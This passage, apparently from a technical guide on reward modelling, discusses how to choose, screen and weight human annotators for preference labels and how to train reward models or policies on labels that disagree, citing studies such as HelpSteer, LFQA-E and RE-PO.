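| Covers diet and exercise | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clear to a new patient | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.88 | 0.52 |

The rubric makes the annotator check the doses and gives them more weight than other facts. If the developer had forgotten the dose item, B would win by 0.85 to 0.81 despite the error. If B's dose were correct, B would win by 0.91 to 0.88, but lowering the weight on clarity from 3 to 2 would put A ahead by 0.92 to 0.90. Checking the doses can settle whether they are correct, but the choice between completeness and clarity still depends on the weights.

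A developer could therefore have annotators check only the doses first, then tell them the result and ask for an overall preference. If each answer has five sentences about doses, the check adds about seven minutes to the comparison. Annotators may still choose different answers, but they will all have the same facts about the doses.

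## Choosing annotators and the number of labels per pair

Asking annotators to check the doses in a medical answer helps only if they can recognise a wrong one. A developer can hire experts in the subject, annotators trained for the project by a vendor, or crowd workers who pick up small tasks on an online marketplace. The developer also has to decide whether to spend the budget on more pairs or more labels per pair.

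### Crowd workers and teachers

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reports how crowd workers and three English teachers rated stories of up to 150 words on a scale of 1 to 5. People wrote half the stories, and GPT-2, now a very old model, wrote the rest. The table gives average ratings for coherence and for relevance to the prompt. The ranges come from three groups of workers who rated the same human-written stories on different days.

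| Raters | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance: human | Relevance: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Workers who saw only one kind of story barely distinguished GPT-2's stories from those written by people, but workers who saw both kinds did much better. This is encouraging for comparison labels, since annotators always see two texts side by side. But GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt, and the answers developers compare today are much closer in quality.

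On human-written stories, the teachers agreed with each other no more than the best group of workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha for coherence of 0.14 in both groups. The teachers' advantage showed mainly on the GPT-2 stories, where their alpha for relevance was 0.54, compared with 0.10 for workers. A developer who tested the two groups only on good texts might have concluded that the teachers weren't worth paying for.

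Three ratings of each of 200 stories cost $144 from crowd workers, $187.50 from teachers the researchers knew and $262.50 from teachers they hired on a freelance site. By the earlier formula, a label with a 10% error rate is worth 1.8 labels with a 20% error rate. If crowd workers had the 20% rate and freelance teachers the 10% rate, even the freelance teachers would be worth roughly what they cost.

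### When expertise matters

Crowd workers judge a text's form more than its content and have trouble assessing usefulness and redundancy, according to findings cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text.

Newer evidence points the same way, but it comes from tasks simpler than comparing two long answers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked a yes-or-no question about each text. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts, as did 165 crowd workers and 13 language models. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers substantially less than recent models did. In *Why They Link* (2026), crowd workers and experts reached a kappa of 0.793 when classifying why people put links in tweets, but the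 paper compared them only on 775 tweets selected because the crowd workers largely agreed with one another.

For longer answers, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) used specialists recruited through vendors. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science prompts and software engineering experience for code. A reward model trained on the resulting 40,476 pairs scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about ten points above the previous best. It's unclear how much the specialists contributed, because the dataset also had harder prompts than its predecessor and was more than four times the size.

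Hwang and colleagues suggest that near-experts may be a better standard than specialists for predicting what general users think. In the diabetes example, newly diagnosed patients could give the overall preference because they are better judges of clarity, and a pharmacist could do the separate dose check.

### Selecting and training annotators

Filtering workers by their record on the platform seems to do little to improve agreement. Karpinska and colleagues found that agreement on coherence, measured by alpha, rose from 0.02 with no filter to 0.14 when workers needed a 90% approval rate, 1,000 approved tasks and an address in an English-speaking country. When they repeated the task on two other days with the same filters and new workers, alpha was −0.03 and 0.13, so the variation between days was as large as the apparent benefit of filtering. Approval rates are a weak filter because clients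 rarely reject work, and an estimated 95% of workers have a rate of at least 98%. A paid test using the project's own kind of text, with planted errors, would be more informative.

Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague set of coding rules raised agreement among people and between people and language models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes unusually detailed guidelines for comparisons. Annotators should consider, in order, whether an answer follows the instructions, whether it is correct, how well it is formatted and how clear it is. The guidelines also define "slightly better", "better" and "much better", with an example of each.

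Such guidelines can prevent misunderstandings, but they also settle matters of taste. Under these guidelines, an incomplete answer counts as less correct and correctness matters more than clarity, so an annotator who follows them should prefer the complete answer about diabetes to the clearer one, even when both have the right doses. Examples can also weaken the rules. Annotators are supposed to pick the shorter answer if two are otherwise tied, but in the example of "slightly better", a longer answer is preferred for its formatting and additional facts.

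For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) hired ten annotators with relevant backgrounds to compare paragraph-length answers against a reference answer. The annotators first practised on 35 comparisons that the researchers had already labelled, and could start only once they reached 90% consistency. Two annotators then judged each pair, with ties allowed, and reached a kappa of about 0.65. That matches the highest figure among the fields in Xu and colleagues' study, where experts had no reference answer. The reference answers may explain as much of this result as the practice does.

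A test of 35 items is also imprecise. To reach 90%, an annotator must get at least 32 right.

| True consistency | Chance of passing on one attempt |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 90% |

The rule keeps out most weak annotators but also fails nearly half of those exactly at the required level. Letting people try again helps them, but each attempt should use new pairs so that they can't pass by remembering the answers.

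Practice helps even when annotators don't have to pass a test. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most crowd workers rated only one or two. Lambert says a typical commercial contract lasts six weeks, with the first weeks spent on calibration, and expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

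### Checking the work as it arrives

Annotators' written explanations may not show what influenced their choices. HelpSteer2-Preference annotators explained each choice in about 100 words on average, and only 5.9% of explanations mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But people told to put correctness first will tend to write about correctness, whatever influenced their choice. Wu's experiment with swapped answers also showed that people can explain choices they never made.

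Training on the explanations didn't help either. A model that learned to write an explanation and then a verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for one that learned only the verdict. Explanations are still useful for finding people who misread the instructions. A minimum length, such as the 20 words that *PlaylistEval* (2026) requires, is weak protection now that annotators can have a chatbot write their explanations.

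Many crowd workers in Karpinska and colleagues' experiments worked too fast to have read the stories properly. Removing those who typically spent under 40 seconds per story discarded 42% of ratings on average. On one day, this raised the average coherence rating of human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' average of 4.38. The platform's own timings would not have revealed the problem, because the platform recorded an average of 360 seconds for one worker whose median time between submissions was 13 seconds.

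A minimum time per comparison is worth enforcing, because reading two 600-word answers takes five minutes at 240 words a minute. A maximum is harder to justify. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found lower agreement when people read for longer, but they probably spend longer on hard pairs, and a time limit wouldn't make those pairs easier.

Fast comparisons can also give misleadingly good results. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two texts and 4.73 minutes to score with a rubric. Comparisons were also better at identifying the text the researchers had designed to be better. However, the researchers estimate that text length could account for about 66% of annotators' above-chance preference for those texts.

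The case for giving annotators breaks rests more on common sense than on measurement. Fan and colleagues' annotators received $2 for a question with four to six comparisons. At the reported seven minutes per comparison, that is about half an hour of close reading at $3 to $4 an hour. Paying annotators enough that they can afford to take breaks may matter more than the breaks themselves.

*COMPASS* (2022) describes an earlier test in which average crowd workers did little better than guessing on a hidden check question about stories. *PlaylistEval* makes 10% of its items trivial questions and discards all ratings from anyone who fails one. This rule is strict for annotators who rate many items. Someone who slips on 2% of trivial questions has an 18% chance of failing at least one of the ten they would see in 100 items.

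Repeating pairs reveals subtler mistakes. Karpinska and colleagues asked two of the teachers to re-rate the stories they had disagreed on most, without seeing their first ratings. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories still in dispute, and the remaining disagreements came from differences in how strictly they rated.

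Ten hidden repeats are too few to judge one annotator's consistency. If an annotator contradicts themselves on 25% of pairs, the margin of error on ten repeats is about 27 percentage points. Developers can pool repeats across annotators to measure the project's overall consistency, then give more repeats to annotators who look unreliable.

### What removing outliers does

HelpSteer2-Preference combined the labels of three to five annotators into one for each pair. The annotators first rated both answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose a level from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely for differences, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

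For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three labels spanned more than two points, and then the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 of the roughly 10,000 pairs. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second.

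Removing outliers is bound to improve agreement because the filter selects for agreement, so the researchers' conclusion that it is an effective way to do so is unsurprising. If three annotators chose among the six levels at random, their labels would span no more than two points on 28% of pairs. After both filters, kappa on the surviving pairs would be between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on whether the step from −1 to +1 counts as one point or two.

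With five labels per pair, the first filter can't remove anything, because at least three annotators must favour the same answer and their labels can't span more than two points. The raw kappa of 0.489 therefore describes the annotators' agreement much better than the filtered one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has the same problem, so we can't tell from its filtered kappas (0.896 for general annotators and 0.894 for science specialists) whether specialists agree with each other more.

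Filtering out pairs on which annotators disagree might still produce a better reward model. A developer could check by training one model on the pairs that remain and another on the same number of pairs from the unfiltered dataset, then testing both on carefully labelled pairs that were not filtered for agreement. Without this test, the developer risks using a filter that mainly removes hard pairs. The filter can also remove an annotator who noticed a wrong dose or did not share the others' preference for longer texts.

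### What 3,000 labels can buy

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels, each correct 80% of the time. Labelling 1,000 pairs three times and taking the majority raises accuracy to

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The alternative is to label 3,000 pairs once. The majority labels are more accurate, but there are only a third as many of them.

For close pairs with random, independent errors, the earlier (1 − 2*e*)² formula gives the effective dataset size. By this formula, the 3,000 single labels are equivalent to 3,000 × 0.6² = 1,080 perfectly labelled pairs, and the 1,000 majority labels to 1,000 × 0.792² = 627. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

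| Accuracy of one label | 3,000 pairs, one label | 1,000 pairs, majority of three | 600 pairs, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 88 | 80 |
| 70% | 480 | 323 | 272 |
| 80% | 1,080 | 627 | 469 |
| 90% | 1,920 | 891 | 580 |

Single labels do best in every row. Asking for a third label only when the first two differ gives the same majority as always collecting three, but uses fewer labels. At 80% accuracy, this takes 2.32 labels per pair on average, so the budget covers about 1,290 pairs. These are equivalent to 811 perfectly labeled pairs, compared with 627 when every pair gets three labels and 1,080 when every pair gets one.

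The advantage of single labels shrinks as pairs become clearer. They carry 72% more information when margins are close to zero, 34% more when 90% of careful readers would prefer the same text, and almost no more when all careful readers would agree.

Costs other than labelling can reverse the result. Suppose each label costs $8 and each pair also needs an expert fact-check, which all its annotators can share. If the check costs more than about $14, three labels per pair become more cost-effective. Repeated labels may also work better than the formula predicts if the reward model memorises individual mistakes, as large models sometimes seem to.

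The HelpSteer datasets provide some evidence that repeated labels help. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 60% or lower on RewardBench's hard chat questions after training on the original HelpSteer, where one person rated each answer. It scored above 80% after training on HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each answer. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and answers and used more ratings in total, so the comparison doesn't test how to divide a fixed budget.

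Neither design corrects a bias that annotators share.

### When repeated labels are worth the money

If 20% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect reward model scores only 80%. Using the majority of three labels per pair raises its score to about 90%, and using the majority of five raises it to 94%. Single labels on more pairs are still more efficient for finding out which of two reward models is better. But developers also need the score to reflect a model's actual accuracy, and they need to trust individual labels when they read through its mistakes.

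A developer may have only 500 suitable pairs on a rare disease. With one label each, they are worth as much as 180 perfectly labeled pairs. Three labels each raise that to 314, and five raise it to 391. The extra labels have diminishing returns, but the developer has no more pairs to label instead.

A project with one label per pair cannot measure agreement. A second label on 400 random pairs would be enough for a reasonable estimate and would use 13% of the 3,000 labels.

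Collecting more labels per pair makes split opinion easier to detect. If readers divide evenly on a pair, three annotators will still all agree 25% of the time, and five will all agree 6% of the time. Where the developer expects legitimate disagreement, such as on sensitive advice or fiction, it makes sense to collect five or more labels per pair on a sample of pairs and keep all of them.

One reasonable way to divide a budget of 3,000 labels is to use 2,000 for training pairs, 400 for second labels on a random sample of those pairs, and 600 for a test set of 200 pairs with three labels each.

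### AI help for annotators

An AI model can help annotators by critiquing each answer, finding evidence or checking claims. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists AI assistants among current proposals for improving labels but warns that it is unclear how practical they are.

Some projects already use language models to help annotators. In *PlaylistEval*, people compare answers about very long videos, and the language model Qwen-3.7-Plus finds the moments relevant to each sentence of an answer. The interface also underlines the differences between the two answers, so annotators don't have to re-read both in full. An interface for comparing research reports could similarly show the cited passage beside each claim. *HelpSteer3-Preference* is more cautious, encouraging annotators to search the web but forbidding them to use language models.

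The main risk is that everyone receives the same wrong advice. In the diabetes example, five of twelve annotators noticed the wrong dose without help. Suppose a critique points out 80% of such errors and annotators accept it, but they rely on it so much that each notices only 20% of the errors it misses. Each annotator then catches 84% of errors overall, up from 42%. But when the critique misses an error, a majority of three annotators will also miss it about 90% of the time. Agreement would be high, and collecting more votes would make the majority even more likely to miss the error.

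Annotators may also defer to a model when they shouldn't, as the Allen Institute's near-experts may have done when they reviewed their disputes with the AI judge. A safer procedure is to have annotators choose first, then show them the model's critique and let them revise, recording both choices. To measure the benefit, the developer can give critiques to a random half of annotators and make some of the critiques deliberately wrong. If annotators who see critiques catch more planted errors but also accept most of the false critiques, they are copying the model rather than checking its claims.

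### AI labels in place of human ones

Nakamura and colleagues make the strongest recent case for AI labels. Apart from one older, weaker model, the language models they tested agreed with the doctoral students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed with each other most on the texts that people disagreed about. The researchers conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically take precedence over an AI one.

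This is good evidence for classifying texts under written rules, but weaker evidence for comparing long answers, where annotators have to check facts and weigh several qualities at once. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, also helped draft most of the rules, which may have made them easier for models to follow.

Older models did worse on long answers. In *LFQA-E*, the best automatic judge matched the human label on 66.8% of English comparisons and 58.9% of Chinese ones. Three annotators with doctorates scored between 73% and 80%, depending on the language and the measure. The models rarely called ties and recognised at most 15% of the pairs that people considered equal. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have closed much of the gap.

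Using several AI judges may not help much, because they can make the same mistakes. When Hwang and colleagues scored research reports with six language models from three companies, the models' scores correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.92, yet each model matched the experts' preferences on only 52% to 57% of pairs. The scores were similar partly because every model received the same instructions and rubrics, but a developer using several judges would probably do the same. A majority vote of three judges that are each 80% accurate is correct 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always err together.

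Wang and colleagues give two other arguments for human labels. The first is that GPT-4, which labelled several popular datasets, favours its own answers and agreed with only 86.0% of RewardBench's labels. The second is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had the strongest models, still hired human specialists in 2025. The second argument is more persuasive because GPT-4 is now obsolete, although companies may also hire specialists to write prompts or test models.

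AI labels can also show where human labels are most useful. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label everything, then sending the texts on which they disagree to people. This finds ambiguous cases cheaply but misses errors all the models share. If an AI judge and a human annotator agree on 750 of 1,000 pairs, and both are wrong on 4% of those, an expert who reviews only the 250 disagreements will miss 30 errors. As with flagged labels, the expert should also check a random sample of the 750 agreements.

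### Does screening remove minority views?

Most of these controls select for agreement, so they can exclude careful annotators who value different qualities in an answer. Suppose an annotator puts clarity ahead of completeness, and this changes their choice on a fifth of practice pairs. Even if they make no mistakes, they will match the answer key only 80% of the time and have a 6% chance of passing the LFQA-E test.

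Outlier removal can have the same effect on individual labels. If three annotators choose −1, −1 and −2 and two choose +3, the HelpSteer2 rule keeps the first three and records that the first answer is slightly better. Averaging all five labels would give a near-tie leaning toward the second answer. The two annotators whose labels were dropped may be patients who found the first answer impossible to follow.

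Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that such differences exist even among experts. One expert's overall preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims. Each pattern is based on about 30 pairs, so the details are uncertain, but screening annotators for agreement could easily have removed one of these experts. Filtering by consistency isn't necessarily safer, because Ghafouri and colleagues' measure could penalise annotators who make careful distinctions.

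A developer can screen annotators for care without selecting for particular preferences. Planted factual errors and attention checks have right answers regardless of an annotator's values, and repeated pairs check whether annotators are consistent with their own earlier choices. A practice test can consist entirely of such items. Keeping careless annotators wouldn't protect minority views, because their random labels would dilute those views along with everyone else's.

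This reply works less well when the developer wants annotators to apply a fixed set of priorities. An annotator who knowingly ignores them is then doing the job badly, even if their own view is reasonable. The developer should at least know how many people the screening test excludes for this reason. One way to find out is to score factual items and matters of taste separately. If older patients catch as many planted errors as other annotators but fail the test more often, the test is excluding them for their preferences.

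## Training a reward model on labels that still disagree

Clear instructions and careful annotators reduce disagreement, but some votes will still split and some labels will still be wrong. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives every label equal weight. A developer can instead soften the labels, leave out doubtful pairs, give reliable annotators more weight, or train a model that predicts a range of scores for each text.

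Several experiments on these methods trained a policy directly, using DPO or a variant of it. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the difference between two reward scores with

$$\Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}$$

The loss is otherwise the same, so a developer can treat the labels the same way when training a reward model, with Δ as the ordinary margin. The gains may not carry over, though, because a reward model also has to score the new texts that a policy generates during reinforcement learning, while DPO learns only from texts already in the dataset.

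### Soft labels and smoothing

If a share *s* of annotators preferred A, the soft-label loss is

$$-s\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when Δ = log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). A seven-to-five split therefore gives a margin of 0.34. This loss equals the average loss over the twelve separate labels, so using vote shares is nearly the same as training on every individual label. Zhang and colleagues tried the latter in *Diverging Preferences*, and the resulting margins didn't reveal which pairs had divided annotators.

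The vote share is unreliable when there are few labels. If 70% of careful readers prefer A, three annotators will all choose A 34% of the time. The target is then 1, which no finite margin can reach. Adding one imaginary vote to each side lowers the target to 4/5 and the margin to 1.39.

A vote share also does not show why annotators split. In the diabetes example, the share is 7/12 whether B contains a wrong dose or both answers are accurate. If both are accurate, a margin of 0.34 fairly reflects what readers think. If B has the wrong dose, ten of the twelve annotators choose A once they know about it, which corresponds to a margin of 1.61. No training method can determine the right margin from the original twelve labels.

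Label smoothing is for pairs with a single label. It uses the same loss but sets the target for every recorded winner to 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, the target margin is 2.20, no matter how clearly one text is better. This limits overconfidence but doesn't correct label errors. In the earlier example, a 20% flip rate reduced A's share of the labels from 90% to 74%. Smoothing with ε at 0.2 would lower the target further, to 64%.

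To undo the flips, the loss has to include the flip rate *e*:

$$-\log\left[(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

With the flip rate *e* set to 0.2, the correction recovers the correct margin of 2.20 when 74% of labels favor one text. But if the other 26% reflect taste, the same correction exaggerates how much readers agree. A developer should therefore estimate *e* from annotators who judge the same pair twice, not from disagreement between annotators. If people contradict themselves on 25% of repeats and their errors are random, *e* is about 0.15. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair when training a policy, which suits human mistakes better than a constant rate.

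Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested smoothing in *RE-PO* with four ways of training a policy and two base models, and found no consistent benefit. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the win rate is corrected for the advantage of length. The corrected win rate rose in four of the eight cases and fell in the other four, for an average change of 0.1 points. Automatic reward models had chosen the winners in the training data, so this is weak evidence about human errors. The texts were ordinary chatbot answers.

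### Margins set by the vote

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, trained a reward model to separate two texts more widely when votes agreed. Their loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m), \qquad m = \frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}$$

where *k* of *n* votes favour the first text. Unanimous votes give *m* = 1 and an even split gives *m* = 0. Collecting new human votes would have cost too much, so the researchers sampled ten verdicts per pair from the language model Llama 3 70B. Those verdicts differ because of random sampling, which isn't the same as ten readers having different tastes. The original human label still decided which text counted as the winner.

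The test set had 150 pairs of summaries and chatbot answers from six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each text. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several correct answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the other 44. On the 25 pairs from WebGPT, the dataset closest to long-form question answering, it fell from 0.68 to 0.64. These samples are too small to establish either change.

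When the votes split evenly, *m* is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary loss, so training still pushes the two scores apart, whereas a soft label of 0.5 would pull them together. The formula also ignores which text the votes favour. If all ten votes contradict the human label, *m* is 1, and training pushes hardest towards a label that may well be wrong. A developer with several human votes per pair would do better to use soft labels.

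### Dropping or down-weighting pairs

A developer down-weights a pair by multiplying its loss by a number between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 drops the pair, which is appropriate when annotators guessed, because an even split between guesses is no evidence that the two texts are equally good. If readers really are divided, a soft label is better because it records the division. A weight of 0.5 halves the pair's loss but still trains the reward model to prefer the recorded winner.

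Deciding which pairs to doubt is the harder problem. Pan and colleagues do this while training the reward model. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled texts with the model's predictions for texts of similar meaning, and penalizes a match more when the label and the prediction differ. It has to match only a set share of the data, so it leaves out the labels whose matches would be penalized most.

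The researchers tested SelectiveRM on chatbot answers, each with its own label, after artificially flipping some of the labels. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error against unaltered labels was 0.083 with ordinary training and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the errors were 0.089 and 0.057. The best of 15 rival methods reached 0.066 on HelpSteer and 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so most of the improvement over ordinary training came from handling the noise at all, not from SelectiveRM's particular method. When the researchers used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward model in reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5 7B, the policy's score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 0.727 to 0.745. SelectiveRM worked best when the share of data it kept was about one minus the flip rate, which nobody knows for human labels without checking a sample.

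Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to which labels are wrong when long texts differ in one detail. The network that measures similarity would probably score two versions of a 600-word diabetes answer as almost identical, even if one gave the wrong dose. As with Cleanlab's flags, the label that looks wrong may then come from the person who caught the error.

Uncertainty can also come from the answers being compared. *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, weights each pair by an estimate of how reliable its two answers are.

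### Giving reliable annotators more weight

Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, prefers A, and two annotators who are right 60% of the time prefer B. If their errors are independent and either text was equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4\times0.4 + 0.1\times0.6\times0.6} = \frac{0.144}{0.180} = 0.8$$

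The numerator is the chance of these three labels if A is better, and the denominator adds the chance of the same labels if B is better. Although the majority chose B, A is four times as likely as B to be the better text. Six of the weaker annotators would all have to choose B to outweigh the stronger one.

This depends on knowing how accurate the annotators are. If the first annotator's accuracy is below 69%, B becomes the more likely winner. An annotator who answers 18 of 20 planted checks correctly has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

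A developer without planted checks can infer accuracy from agreement. If *q*₁₂ is the agreement rate between annotators 1 and 2, and errors are independent, then

$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2q_{12}-1)(2q_{13}-1)}{2q_{23}-1}$$

In the example, the first annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while the others agree with each other on 52%. The formula gives 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so *a*₁ is 0.9. But even with 2,400 shared pairs, the 52% is uncertain by two points either way, so the 0.04 could be anything from 0 to 0.08.

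The expectation-maximization algorithm extends this idea to many annotators. It starts with a provisional answer for each pair, such as the majority vote, and scores each annotator against those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who scored well, and repeats both steps until the answers and scores stop changing much.

#### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

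In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used this algorithm to prepare labels for training a policy. They estimated how often each annotator answered A, B or "tie" when each was the true answer. They dropped pairs whose most probable answer was a tie, and gave the remaining pairs more weight when annotators agreed.

The researchers used data in which human annotators disagreed, but the annotators were comparing chatbot answers, not long reports. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 identified annotators. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. They found differences between these positions, but a position's score doesn't measure any one person's reliability.

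The reliability method raised win rates over ordinary training in 32 of 36 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had failed badly. Ordinary training on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, a variant of DPO, lowered Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With the reliability method, the score fell only to 26.1%.

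Most of the DPO gain came from the new labels. Without the agreement weights, the length-corrected win rate was still 37.5%. But estimating reliability raised the share of ties on MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so some of the benefit may come from dropping close pairs. Dropping the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence gave a win rate of 36.1%. A better comparison would drop as many pairs as the paper's method does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

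The weights also don't measure how likely a label is to be right. If two annotators who are each 60% accurate agree on a pair of texts, the pair gets full weight, although the label is right only 69% of the time. An evenly split pair always gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one. When Huang and colleagues let the weights fall to zero, the win rate dropped back to 35.5%, the same as ordinary DPO.

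#### RE-PO

RE-PO also trains a policy, but it can work with one label per pair because the policy's own prediction acts as a second opinion. Let *p* be the policy's predicted chance that the recorded winner is better, and η the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

$$w = \frac{p\eta}{p\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training uses *w* as a soft label, and each annotator's η moves towards the average of *w* over their labels. Suppose an annotator picks a text to which the policy assigns a 30% probability of being better. If η is 0.9, *w* is 0.79 and training favours the annotator's choice. If η is 0.6, *w* is 0.39 and training favours the other text.

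Cao and colleagues first tested RE-PO on the automatically labelled data they had used for smoothing, treating all the labels as if they came from one annotator. The length-corrected win rate rose in all eight cases, by 3.4 points on average, and was higher than with smoothing in six. The largest gain was 7.0 points, for DPO with Mistral 7B, but it fell to between 1.6 and 4.9 points with other starting values for η or other update speeds.

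They also used MultiPref's human labels, with a separate η for each of the 227 annotators. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama. They didn't compare this with a single η for everyone, so it's unclear whether telling annotators apart helped. In another test, they flipped labels at random, which is the kind of error the formula assumes, and found that RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true reliability.

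The two methods rate MultiPref's annotators very differently. RE-PO's reliability estimates cluster near 1, while those of Huang and colleagues average 0.65. The scales differ because Huang and colleagues include ties. But their method also assumes that each pair has one true answer, so any split vote must contain errors. In RE-PO, the policy can predict 50% for a close pair, and then neither choice counts against the annotator.

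### When a minority looks unreliable

Suppose ten annotators label every pair without making mistakes. Eight put completeness first and two put clarity first, so the two groups disagree on 30% of pairs. Expectation-maximization would treat the majority's answers as the truth and estimate the other two annotators' accuracy at 70%. An annotator who errs at random on 30% of pairs would get the same score.

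The developer can distinguish these cases by comparing the low-scoring annotators with each other. Two careless annotators with 70% accuracy would agree on 58% of pairs, but the two who put clarity first agree on all of them. Repeating pairs would also distinguish the cases.

RE-PO can even reverse a minority's labels. Suppose an annotator keeps choosing texts that the policy gives a 20% chance of being preferred. If η starts at 0.9 and the policy doesn't change, full updates lower η to 0.69, then 0.36, then 0.12. Once η falls below 0.5, training treats this person's choice as evidence for the other text. Real updates are more gradual and the policy also learns from the labels, but anyone whose preferences differ from the starting model's is at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues call MultiPref's low-scoring annotators noisy, but their estimates show only that these people disagreed with the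 policy.

It is fairer to weight annotators by how well they catch planted factual errors, but it makes sense to use those weights only for factual judgements. An annotator who often misses wrong doses can still be a good judge of clarity.

Weighting annotators by reliability does little if they are all about equally inconsistent, because the weighted vote is then nearly the same as a majority vote. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of their pairs of similar prompts in the PRISM dataset, and on about a third in PluriHarms. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so these figures aren't error rates.

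### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can predict how likely each score is instead of giving a single number. The one in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 9 and takes their probabilities from a language model's predictions for the next token. The chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} P(s_A = s)\,P(s_B < s)$$

and training raises this chance for the recorded winner. In principle, such a model can distinguish an answer that half of readers would rate 8 and half would rate 4 from one that everybody would rate 6. But the final reward is the average rating, which is 6 for both, so reinforcement learning ignores the difference unless the developer also uses the spread.

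The researchers say their model can capture disagreement among annotators, but their main experiments test accuracy and calibration instead. They trained on about 130,000 existing pairs, each with one recorded winner and no added noise, and none of the main tests focused on long texts. With the same 32-billion-parameter base model, training with the new loss gave accuracy 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than training with Bradley–Terry. In a role-play test, the model trained with the new loss picked the better answer 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.4% for Bradley–Terry and 71.0% for Bradley–Terry with a margin. After training on additional general data, the margin version outperformed the new loss, 75.3% to 74.4%.

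Comparisons between two texts can't show which of them divides readers. An even split could mean that readers give A either 1 or 9 and always give B 5, or the reverse. To tell which, the developer needs comparisons with other texts or direct ratings. Using datasets with several labels per pair, Zhang and colleagues did find that models predicting a spread of scores were better at identifying pairs with split labels.

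An ensemble of reward models measures a different kind of uncertainty. The developer trains several models on resampled prompts and shifts their scores to a common zero. Suppose five models score text X at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and text Y at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 2.9 and 3.0. Y has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.0. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves X at 0.93 and Y at about zero. Using this lower score as the reward discourages the policy from writing texts that only some of the models score highly.

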